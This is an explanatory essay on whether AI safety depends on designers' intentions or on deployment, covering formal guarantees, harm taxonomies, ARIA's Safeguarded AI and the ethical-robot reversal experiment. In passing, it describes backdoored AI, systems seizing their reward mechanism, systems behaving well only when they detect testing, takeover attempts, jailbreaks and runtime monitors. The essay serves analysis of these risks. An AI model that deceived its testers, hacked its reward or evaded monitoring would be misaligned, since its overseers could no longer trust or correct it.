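# Does AI safety depend on designers' intentions or on deployment and misuse?

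## What is the disagreement about?

AI safety is the field of research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. People in the field disagree about where the effort should go. Some focus on the system itself and want its developer to show, by proof if possible, that it does what it should and nothing harmful. Others think such a demonstration proves less than it seems to, because the developer may have bad aims or be careless, and because people can misuse well-behaved software. They focus on measures around the system, such as limits on who may use it and safeguards against damage from its output.

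The designer, or developer, is the person or organisation that builds and trains a system and decides its purpose. The deployer puts the system into service and sets the conditions under which it runs, and users give it tasks. One company can fill all three roles. The deployment context consists of the system's users, the tools and data it can reach, its permissions, and the institutions and defences around it.

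### The design view and the deployment view

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is a leading statement of the design view. It proposes basing safety on three components: a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do; a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; and a verifier, which checks whether the system meets the specification under the world model. If the check succeeds, the developer has a formal guarantee. This is a proof that the system meets its specification if the stated assumptions hold, or a proven bound on the probability that it does.

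Mathematical proof is attractive because it can cover every input, including a hostile user's. Testers try the inputs that occur to them, and an attacker may think of others. So the design view does take misuse into account. But Dalrymple and colleagues concede that technical solutions will not suffice unless the whole world adopts them.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) support the deployment view by comparing making an AI model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The strongest version of the argument is that whether an output does harm depends on who asked for it, what they want it for, what equipment they own and who checks their work. Those facts mostly lie outside the model, and better training will not change that. Protection therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as access control,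 meaning rules or mechanisms that decide who may use which capabilities, or downstream defences where the harm would occur, as when a manufacturer screens orders for DNA. Supporters can add that if the person who writes a system's specification wants to do harm, even a flawless proof that the system meets the specification certifies a harmful system.

Part of the disagreement is about what "safety" means. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe a long-standing distinction in fields such as nuclear energy, where "safety" means preventing accidents and "security" means stopping people who intend harm. Some AI researchers use "safety" for both and others do not, which has practical effects. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grant programme, for example, explicitly excludes research on securing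 systems against adversaries. Legislators who use the older meaning could pass an "AI safety" law that leaves out attackers, when the academics who asked for it had assumed it would cover them. Agreeing on definitions would not end the disagreement, which is also about what a designer's good intentions can achieve.

### Three senses of "the designer's intention"

"Designers' intentions" can refer to what the designers want, what they specify, or what the system does. The specification can differ from what the designers want, and the system's behaviour can differ from the specification.

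Dalrymple and colleagues describe both failures. It is hard to write a specification for an open-ended task without leaving a substantial gap between the specification and what its writers want. Even if the specification is correct, training may not produce a system that follows it. For example, a system rewarded through human feedback could get a high reward by pleasing the humans or by seizing control of the mechanism that delivers the reward.

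A formal guarantee shows that a system's behaviour matches its specification. On its own, it doesn't show that the specification captures what the designers wanted, and it has no bearing on whether what they wanted was decent. The two camps can therefore talk past each other. One person calls a system safe because it provably does what its designers specified, and a critic replies that designers can be malicious. Both claims can be true of the same system, because the first is about whether it follows its specification and the second is about the designers' intentions.

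People may not even agree on which intentions are decent. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, gives the examples of a system that the Islamic State builds to enforce its version of religious law and a Western system that enforces liberal democracy. Each would do exactly what its designers wanted, and each might look malevolent to the other side.

### One tool and four ways for it to do harm

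Suppose an AI system helps laboratories design DNA sequences. A researcher describes what they need, such as an enzyme that breaks down a certain plastic. The system proposes a sequence, and a manufacturer makes the physical DNA. Harm could come from any one of four sources, even if everyone else behaves well.

Suppose a malicious designer has planted a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only on a secret signal. The tool works as advertised for nearly every customer, but on the signal it proposes harmful sequences. The laboratory follows its rules, and the deployer bought the product in good faith. The tool does exactly what its designer wants, and the designer lied about it in the published specification.

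A careless designer wants a harmless tool and writes a specification that forbids every sequence on a list of known hazards, then stops. An honest researcher receives a sequence that is dangerous and not on the list. The behaviour satisfies the specification, so a proof would have gone through without trouble, but the specification falls short of the wish. (Another careless designer might write an excellent specification and never check the system against it. A proof would help there.)

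A system can behave as its designers wished and specified even when a user has a harmful purpose. The user conceals that purpose, and each answer the system gives would be unobjectionable if someone else had asked for it.

In the last case, nobody intends harm. The designer built and checked the tool for closed laboratories, where trained staff review each proposal before anyone orders DNA. A firm then connects it directly to automated production and sells the results for use outdoors. The firm may have followed every instruction and may hold the designer's guarantee. But the guarantee relied on a world model that assumes a person reviews each design and nothing leaves the building, and neither is true in the new setting.

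### Accident, negligence and misuse

An accident, in the strict sense, is harm that nobody wanted and that ordinary care would not have prevented. Negligence is unwanted harm that someone failed to take proper care to avoid. Misuse is harm that a person causes by using a system for a harmful end, whether or not the system malfunctions. The designer who relied on an incomplete list was negligent if a competent colleague would have seen the omission. Otherwise, the harm was an accident. The same test applies to the firm that took the tool outdoors. The designer with the backdoor does not fit well into any of these categories, because he built the harm into the system.

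Some definitions make a designer who wants to cause harm hard to place. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind document, defines misuse as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. A third category, mistakes, covers harmful consequences that the system did not foresee and the developer did not intend. All three definitions assume that the developer does not intend the harm, so none applies when the developer does. This is a reasonable simplification for a company planning its own precautions, and Shah and colleagues say that their categories are not exhaustive, but it does not suit a regulator who must deal with every company.

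Qi and colleagues explain that accidents and misuse also require different kinds of reasoning. Past data support an estimate of how often a fault will occur by accident, but not of how often an attacker will cause one. A failure that would occur by chance once in a million uses may occur every time for someone who has learned how to trigger it. Engineers therefore estimate probabilities for accidents and plan for the worst case against attackers. The deployer of the DNA tool could infer very little from a low accident rate about what a determined customer could get from the tool. The distinction is sometimes blurred, since many people provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour out of curiosity or for fun.

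In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger distinguish negligence from simple error. Alongside human error and human "terror", they list people who "rationally" accept a small chance of a very large disaster for personal gain. An example, they suggest, would probably be the owner of a large AI company who ranks profit above safety. They put "rationally" in quotation marks because such people ignore how many others are taking the same gamble. Turchin and Denkenberger also say that real disasters usually combine failures at several levels, including missing regulation, short-sighted managers, programmers and operators. But they think most accidents have one main contributor, and that prevention should focus on that contributor. If they are right, it makes sense to ask whether safety depends on designers or on deployment,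 though the answer will differ from case to case.

### Yampolskiy's grid

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made what he believed was the first systematic attempt to classify the ways an AI system becomes dangerous. He classified them by four kinds of cause and two stages. The examples below are his.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
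| On purpose | Cyber weapons; sabotage by an insider | A hacker alters a working system; an owner orders it to do harm |
| By mistake | Faulty code; goals out of line with human values | A misheard command; a badly thought-out order |
| Environment | A complete system recovered from an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory |
| Independently | A self-improving system acquires aims of its own | A system that passed every test for years attempts to take over |

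His main claim is that deliberate malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety, ahead of the design mistakes that occupied most researchers at the time. He gives two reasons. First, a malicious designer can build in every other kind of unsafe feature, which makes such a system the most dangerous and the hardest to defend against. Second, sceptics who dismiss AI risk as a side effect that may never appear, and only in particular implementations, cannot say the same of a system that somebody made dangerous on purpose.

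The first reason is sound, but it only concerns how bad the worst case is. It doesn't show how many malicious designers there are, or whether they could build anything as capable as the systems of large, well-meaning companies. Yampolskiy offers no figures on either point. He also admits that where to draw the line between malevolent AI and a merely more effective weapon is an open problem.

### Critch and Russell's decision tree

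Critch and Russell (2023) object in *TASRA* that the grid is not exhaustive, because it presumes that a system's creators share a single intention. Sometimes nobody's intention explains the harm, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes.

Critch and Russell's own taxonomy is a decision tree for harms on the scale of a whole society. The first question is whether a unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the case is one of diffused responsibility. If so, the next question is whether the creators expected a major impact on society. If they did not, the result was "bigger than expected", like a laboratory leak or a research prototype that someone repurposed. If they expected a major impact but foresaw no substantial risk, it was "worse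 than expected". If they foresaw the risk and did not want the harm, but let it happen as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence, they showed willful indifference, which is the tree's version of serious negligence. If they wanted to hurt someone, the case is criminal weaponization, or state weaponization if they acted for a government.

The tree assigns every case to a category, but Critch and Russell remark that this alone proves little, since one could also sort risks exhaustively by whether the day of the month is a prime number. For the present question, the tree's main weakness is how it handles users. After the opening question, every branch depends on what the creators expected and wanted, yet the examples of criminal weaponization include a delivery-drone program that was written by people who were not criminals and that somebody else converts to carry explosives. Counting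 whoever modifies a system as a creator would resolve that case, but not the case of a malicious customer of the DNA tool, who modifies nothing. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that *TASRA* also takes no account of how many humans, if any, are involved in causing a catastrophe.

### The MIT repository and its numbers

The third scheme began as a revision of Yampolskiy's. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected the risks that existing frameworks describe and tried to sort them with his grid, changing the categories until they fitted. The result, the Causal Taxonomy, records three things about each risk separately: the entity that causes it (human or AI), whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. Applying the definitions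 of all three schemes to the DNA tool gives roughly this:

| Source of harm | Yampolskiy | Critch and Russell | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious designer | On purpose, before deployment | Criminal or state weaponization | Human, intentional, before deployment or "other" |
| Careless designer | By mistake, before deployment | Bigger or worse than expected; willful indifference if the designer foresaw the risk | Human or AI, unintentional, before deployment or "other" |
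| Malicious user | On purpose, after deployment | Criminal weaponization, with some strain | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| Unsuitable setting | By mistake, after deployment | Bigger than expected, or diffused responsibility | Human or "other", unintentional, after deployment |

None of the schemes has a category for the setting itself. Yampolskiy uses "environment" to mean cosmic rays and alien signals, not the setting where a system is used. Anyone using these schemes has to classify an unsuitable setting as somebody's mistake, which is awkward for supporters of the deployment view, who think the setting matters most.

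The March 2026 version of the repository paper covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents, of which Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 by cause. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%, and the rest have no clear intent. By timing, 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it, while 25% span both stages or do not specify one. These are shares of the risks described in documents, not of harms that occurred, and Slattery and colleagues did not record likelihood or severity. They define an "intentional" risk as the expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which can apply to an AI system as well as a person, so the 35% is not the share of risks that come from malicious people.

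The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the repository, also applied the same taxonomy to reported harms. It used a language model to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports from the public and experts. The model classified about half of the incidents as intentional and only 2% as pre-deployment. The intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the initiative's timeline. Reporting is voluntary and the model makes errors, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

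The 2% is not strong support for the deployment view, because systems seldom hurt anyone before they are put into service, and a careless specification or a backdoor would also do its damage after release. The figure for intent is more informative. If about half of reported incidents are the expected result of someone pursuing a goal, engineers could remove every malfunction and still leave a large share of present harm. However, most incidents in the database's largest category, "malicious actors", are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. Dalrymple and colleagues are mainly worried about safety-critical systems and AI more intelligent than people, and a record of scams is little evidence about either.

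## What does a formal guarantee about an AI system promise?

Aircraft, nuclear power stations and medical devices must pass strict safety certification before they go into service. Dalrymple and colleagues think it plausible that some AI systems will soon be at least as critical to safety, and want those systems to meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, the developer would have to show that the system is safe. They call the family of methods that would let a developer show this mathematically "guaranteed safe AI".

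The guarantee is only as good as the specification and the assumptions behind it.

### World model, specification and verifier

One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a self-driving car. The world model has to predict what could happen after each action the car might take, so it describes the roads, the weather, other vehicles, pedestrians, and the car's own brakes and sensors. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety.

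The model also has to represent what engineers don't know. If they know that a sensor misses one object in ten thousand, the model can include that probability. But nobody can put reliable odds on what a particular pedestrian will do next. In such cases, the model can list possible behaviours without probabilities, and the guarantee has to hold for every one of them.

The car's specification is a "rulebook", a set of formal rules, some of which take priority over others. Writing the rules for the whole car rather than for its parts helps, because an engineer can formally define a collision more easily than correct recognition of a pedestrian.

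A general-purpose assistant needs something broader, such as a rule against causing harm, which requires a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, that an action causes harm if its result is worse than some default outcome and a different action would have led to something better. Suppose a car brakes late and bruises its passenger. If the default is arriving unhurt, and earlier braking would have prevented the bruise, the late braking caused harm. What counts as harm depends heavily on the choice of default. If the default for a patient with a fatal disease is death, a medical system that withholds an effective drug does no harm on this definition.

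The verifier brings the parts together. In the formal version of the framework:

- The policy, π, is the system's behaviour. Given everything the system has observed and done so far, π gives the probability of each possible next action.
- The world model, m, takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system will observe and what state will follow. It returns a set, and not a single distribution, to allow for the pedestrian whose odds nobody knows.
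- The specification, ψ, gives a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of policy and world model, such as the probability that the car hits someone.
- The verifier, V, computes ψ(π, m) or estimates it as a range.

The system qualifies if the verifier's result is within permitted limits, such as below one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues write that collective deliberation would ideally determine how much risk is acceptable.

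None of this requires anyone to understand how the AI works inside. An opaque neural network can propose a route, and the verifier can check the route before the car follows it. Under the framework, no output from the AI takes effect until the verifier approves it.

The DNA tool from the previous section would work similarly. Its world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease, and its specification would require it to reject sequences that could help make a pathogen or toxin while accepting useful ones. The verifier would check that each sequence's risk of harmful application stayed below a cautious limit.

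Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scales run from nothing at all to ideals that nobody expects to reach soon:

| Component | Weak version | Stronger version | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the proof holds in every possible world |
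| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure | A proof short enough for a person to read and check |

A developer can combine models of different rigor in one system, such as a rigorous model of a self-driving car's sensors and a looser one of the people around the car. Engineers already build world models by hand for aircraft controllers and parts of self-driving cars. For something like the world economy, they would probably have to let a machine learn the model and then check what it had learned.

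### From proof to probability bound

A proof is the strongest guarantee, and a proven bound on the probability of a violation is the next best. Such a bound is "sound" if, relative to the world model, the true probability can never exceed it.

A weaker kind of guarantee holds only in the long run. For example, a testing program might come with a proof that it would cover every possible input if it ran for ever. That is better than haphazard testing, but after a week nobody knows how much the program has missed. Some methods also provide a formula for what they have not yet covered, so the developer can stop after a finite time and still state a bound. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require at least such a bound.

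People don't have to trust an AI that finds a proof, because they can check the proof with a small program they understand. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it.

### Why not just test the system?

Developers mostly rely on tests, including red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults before others do. Red-teaming finds real faults, which the developer can then fix. Dalrymple and colleagues object that failing to find a fault doesn't show that there is none. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

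Even a perfect test record supports only a limited conclusion about safety. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. "Probably" is a little strong, since a car that averages one failure every million miles would have about a 37% chance of completing that test without one. The record would also no longer apply if conditions changed, for example if other drivers became more aggressive around autonomous cars once they were used to them.

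They expect both problems to get worse as AI improves. Powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will differ from those in the tests. A capable system might also notice signs that it is being tested and behave well only for that reason.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is good support for having a theory but weaker support for having proofs, because bridge engineers work with estimated loads and safety margins rather than proving that a bridge will stand.

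Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proofs depend on assumptions, just as tests do. They claim that a proof has the advantages of covering every input and of making its assumptions explicit in a world model, where a regulator can challenge them. They recommend a portfolio in which developers keep using cheap tests for some protection now while researchers work on stronger guarantees.

### Monitoring at run time

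Since the world model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues would keep checking it after release. A monitor compares what the system observes with what the model allows. If the observations do not fit the model, the guarantee no longer applies and the monitor disables the system. A car cannot safely switch itself off at speed, so it also needs a trustworthy backup controller to bring it to a safe state. The backup has a more modest specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the road.

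Developers can also shorten the period that a guarantee has to cover. The system runs for a fixed time, then stops or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. In one design for a car, the verifier only has to show that for the next couple of steps the car will stay in a position from which a backup controller could rescue it. It doesn't have to show that the main controller is safe.

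Monitoring makes sense for a conditional guarantee because it checks whether the conditions still hold. Some critics think these precautions show that the guarantee isn't real, since a real one would make monitoring pointless. That would be true only if the guarantee were unconditional.

### The risk outside the proof

A short calculation shows how much those conditions matter. Let H be the event that the system causes serious harm during some period. Let S be harm that the specification rules out, and U harm that it does not cover. Let A be the event that all the assumptions hold. The verifier has shown that the probability of S, given A, is at most e.

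1. Any harm is of one kind or the other (or both), so P(H) ≤ P(S) + P(U).
2. Harm of kind S happens either while the assumptions hold or when they fail, so P(S) = P(S and A) + P(S and not A).
3. The guarantee limits the first of these, so P(S and A) ≤ e. The other cannot be more probable than the failure of the assumptions itself, so P(S and not A) ≤ P(not A).

Putting these together gives

**P(H) ≤ e + P(not A) + P(U).**

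Suppose e is 0.000001, or one in a million, the assumptions have a 0.01 chance of failing, and harm outside the specification has a probability of 0.02. The total is then at most 0.030001, or about 3%. The part the proof covers, e, is about one thirty-thousandth of that. If the developer proved a bound a thousand times smaller, the total would still be about 3%. Halving the probability of harm outside the specification would reduce it to about 2%.

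These numbers are only an illustration, and the result is an upper limit because a false assumption often does no damage, as when a car misjudges its grip on an empty road. The proof can still be worth the effort. If the car would have had a one in five chance of a collision without the verified controller, the controller removes most of that danger. The remaining risk is a matter for engineering judgement, testing and controls on use.

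Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that accounts for one way a guarantee's assumptions can fail, which is an error in the world model. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system meets its specification for n steps. The system will then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and n is 100, this lower bound is about 99%, and the remaining 1% is the 0.01 in the example above. With 10,000 steps, the bound falls to about 37%. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes, which is a good reason to keep guarantees short and renew them often.

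The 0.01 for failed assumptions applies only to accidents, because an attacker would look for the assumption that is easiest to break. Hackers have already defeated some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware, even though the mathematics was presumably correct. The guarantee also doesn't cover the DNA tool's malicious customer unless the specification and the world model account for what customers do with the product.

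A guarantee covers only the systems that have one, so Dalrymple and colleagues call technical work "not sufficient if the solutions are not globally implemented". They hope that guarantees would make cooperation easier, since rivals could check a proof without having to trust each other, much as inspections have made some nuclear treaties possible. They also expect the cost per system to fall once good specifications and verification tools exist, which would reduce the temptation to skip the work, but neither easier cooperation nor lower costs would help with a developer who does not want to take part.

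### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Most of the criticism of guaranteed safe AI concerns the world model. Proofs are about symbols, and somebody has to connect the symbols to physical things. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which ruled out failures from certain bugs in the code. No proof covered the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the rover's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk. Companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars and use formal methods, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. The critics conclude that the best anyone can hope for is a guarantee about a rough approximation of the world, over a short period.

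Supporters reply that a rough approximation may be enough if all its errors are on the cautious side. Such a model, called a sound over-approximation, allows everything that could really happen and perhaps some things that could not. For example, a model might specify only that a machine's temperature is below 50 degrees. A proof that relies on that limit is valid as long as the true temperature stays below 50.

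A more cautious world model makes the verifier reject more harmless actions. If a car's model allowed for any pedestrian to leap in any direction at any speed, the verifier would never allow the car to drive. Whether a model can be cautious enough to cover what can really happen and still let the system do useful work will vary from one field to another.

DNA is a hard test for formal guarantees. Critics argue that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the whole body, which has about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, one much simpler than a human cell. A simulation would also need accurate starting data, which would be hard to collect. Scientists at Google took years to map one-millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple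 and colleagues acknowledge the data problem. They write that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

The reply is that a safety check could show that a virus cannot infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without predicting the course of an illness. The check would have to model how proteins interact on a tiny patch of cell membrane, which is a far smaller problem than modelling a body. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

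This is a strong answer to the claim that a full simulation is necessary, though supporters admit that the complete scheme is beyond present abilities. But it replaces the broad question of whether a sequence could cause harm with the narrower one of whether a virus could enter a human cell. A sequence might do harm in some other way, for instance if someone inserted it directly into a person's genome. The narrower specification is easier to verify because it leaves out such cases, which would count towards U in the calculation above.

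Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that good enough world models must be possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably. They reason that if the world is predictable enough for an AI to do that, it is predictable enough for a verifier to model, but I don't think this follows.

 

An AI can choose plans that avoid situations it finds hard to predict, and its knowledge may be stored in a network that nobody can interpret. But a verifier needs a model that people can audit and that covers every plan the AI might propose.

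Human behaviour is the hardest thing to model. Supporters accept that their approach suits fields with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids and supply chains, better than problems that depend on what particular individuals do. They also say it is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule against harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, so the rule would need a very detailed world model. A cautious model would have to allow for a reader doing anything at all with an answer, so hardly any useful answer would satisfy the rule.

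Each guarantee would cover only one application, but supporters hope to produce them fast enough to cover a great many. That would protect the power grid and the water supply, but it would leave out the general-purpose assistants that most people use.

The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help with modelling, and progress in proof-writing cannot settle that dispute. Critics accept that AI is getting better at writing proofs, but they see much less evidence that it can build accurate models of biology or collect the data such models need. They argue that experts have already put millions of hours into those problems, so even an AI as good as a human expert might not transform them, and help from a superhuman AI would come too late. Supporters expect a more modest contribution, with AI drafting parts of a formal model, looking for counterexamples and pointing out gaps, while human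 experts review the result. Programming assistants already do similar work on code.

### What engineers had verified by 2026

The best results are in software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, built formally verified components into real vehicles in a programme called HACMS. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that these components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by red teams, even on a manned helicopter. The drawback was the labour of writing proofs, which has tended to scale poorly with the size of the system.

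AI is changing that. On miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems for proof-writing systems, the success rate rose from 26% to 63% in roughly the year to late 2024. But mathematics problems are much tidier than industrial software, and AI has also made it much faster to write unverified code. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

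The largest test of the guaranteed-safe approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

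The plan has changed a good deal since then. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for that work into tools for formal modelling and verification.

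It then cancelled the planned second phase of its work on physical applications, although existing projects were to run to completion. One of them has produced mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the cancellation to the pace of AI progress and says that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get the same capabilities without one. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA had thus come to doubt the prospect of global implementation, which Dalrymple and colleagues had made a condition of their 2024 proposal.

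The cancellation means the programme will produce less evidence on the point critics dispute most, but it doesn't show that the physical modelling had failed, since ARIA gives other reasons for cancelling. ARIA now puts cybersecurity first, and is spending £22 million on eight projects whose targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an article about the funding, treats it as an open question whether AI-assisted proofs can secure industrial software at a useful scale and speed. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

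Other specialists also regard the work as unfinished. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts to rank the most important tasks in the field. Formal verification of security properties came ninth, as something still to "establish". The task they describe is to build provable mechanisms against specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system sending data out without authorisation, which is a much smaller goal than proving that the system is safe. (One of the report's authors co-founded a company that could benefit from that recommendation, as the report discloses.)

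None of this work guarantees how a frontier model will behave in general. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks directly, but the methods often apply only to restricted kinds of network, and the properties usually concern simple relations between inputs and outputs. Ammann doubts that a conventional proof is practical even for a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. She proposes having AI search instead for a "certificate", a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which is like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. If it falls at every step, the system must settle down. This kind of certificate needs a precise definition of stability, and there is no comparable definition of a good answer to an arbitrary question. Ammann's list of possible applications includes cryptographic libraries, medical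 devices and wastewater plants, but no general-purpose chatbot.

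## What is a guarantee worth if the designer is malicious?

A formal guarantee depends on mathematics and on the people who write the specification, build the world model, run the verifier and tell customers which system the result applies to. A dishonest company that does all of this itself can write a harmful specification and prove that its system complies, prove something true about one system and sell another, or do without a guarantee.

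In the inequality from the previous section, P(H) ≤ e + P(not A) + P(U), U includes harm that the specification permits or even requires. Selling a different system from the one in the proof violates the assumption in A that the proof describes the product. Reducing e does not protect the customer from either problem, and a company that offers no guarantee has no value of e to report.

### Reversing an ethical robot

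Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that a helpful specification can differ very little from a harmful one. They used two humanoid Nao robots, one standing in for a person and the other acting as her assistant. The "person" had to walk to one of two buttons on the floor. One button brought a reward and the other a penalty, and only the assistant knew which was which.

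The assistant ran an "ethical layer", a program that assesses possible actions before the robot takes them. About once a second, the program predicted which button the person was heading for and simulated where both robots would end up under each of five options: do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either button. It then scored each result. If the scores differed enough, the assistant took the best option.

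An outcome was good for a robot if it ended up far from the wrong button. Call the score for the person q_h and the score for the assistant q_e. Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions of the program:

| Version | Score to maximise | Person heads for the right button | Person heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Assistant does nothing | Assistant points to the right button |
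| Competitive | q_e | Assistant goes there itself and blocks her | Assistant takes the right button and lets her lose |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Assistant points her to the wrong button | Assistant does nothing |

The versions differed by a single line of code, and the assistant had the same knowledge of the game and made the same predictions of what the person would do. In the 2018 version of their paper, Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", because a robot needs the same abilities to behave ethically as to behave unethically. For example, to protect people from losses, it has to know what would make them lose.

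This was a toy experiment, and a large neural network has no single line of code that sets its ethics, but the experiment illustrates what a proof leaves open. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, had already applied model checking, which automatically explores the states a program can reach, to a similar ethical program. They verified that it would choose actions that kept people out of harm's way whenever it could. Their method assumes that somebody has already chosen suitable ethical priorities. With a minus sign in front of q_h, the same kind of check could prove that the robot always steers people towards the penalty.

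Vanderelst and Winfield concluded in 2016 that engineering cannot prevent such misuse and that legislation is needed. They considered making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They wrote that this is feasible but would be unlikely to deter determined designers or hackers.

By 2018 they were more pessimistic. They saw no technical way to stop an unscrupulous manufacturer from building in subtle behaviours to exploit customers, although industry standards and the fear of exposure would discourage it. They worried even more about hackers. An explicitly ethical robot's behaviour depends on a few rules, so an intruder who changed those rules across a fleet of driverless cars could turn the cars into weapons. They ended with "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots. Winfield wrote in *Why ethical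 robots might not be such a good idea after all*, published on Robohub, that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

The argument for leaving ethics out of robots is stronger when the threat is hackers than when it is malicious manufacturers. A manufacturer who wants an aggressive robot can write the harmful rule himself, whether or not anyone else builds ethical robots.

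### Does the proof describe this machine?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI point out that even if the specification is good and the proof is sound, a buyer still has to know that the proof describes the machine they were sold. For example, if a DNA synthesiser came with a proof that it can't make dangerous sequences, the buyer would have to confirm that the circuits match the design and that nobody has added a backdoor. That might mean taking the machine apart and checking it against the full hardware and software plans. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it this way, because it runs on a company's computers.

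The critics conclude that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspection, with access to the hardware, the source code and the tools that built them. They doubt that leading AI companies would agree to this, and warn that so much access would create new security risks. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that rivals could check each other's proofs without trusting each other. If the critics are right, that hope is only partly justified, because rivals could check the mathematics this way but would still have to trust someone's account of the machine.

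Computer scientists knew about this problem long before modern AI. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He explained that he had tampered with a compiler, the program that translates the source code programmers write into code a machine can run. Whenever the compiler translated the Unix login program, it added a secret way in for Thompson. Someone could read the source code of both the login program and the compiler and find no trace of it.

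Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not entirely create themselves, and that no amount of checking source code will protect them. Even a proof about source code doesn't guarantee how the program will behave if someone has rigged the compiler. Verification engineers can instead prove properties of the compiled code, as they have for seL4 on some processors, but then they have to trust the processor. Thompson expected tampering to get harder to detect at each lower level.

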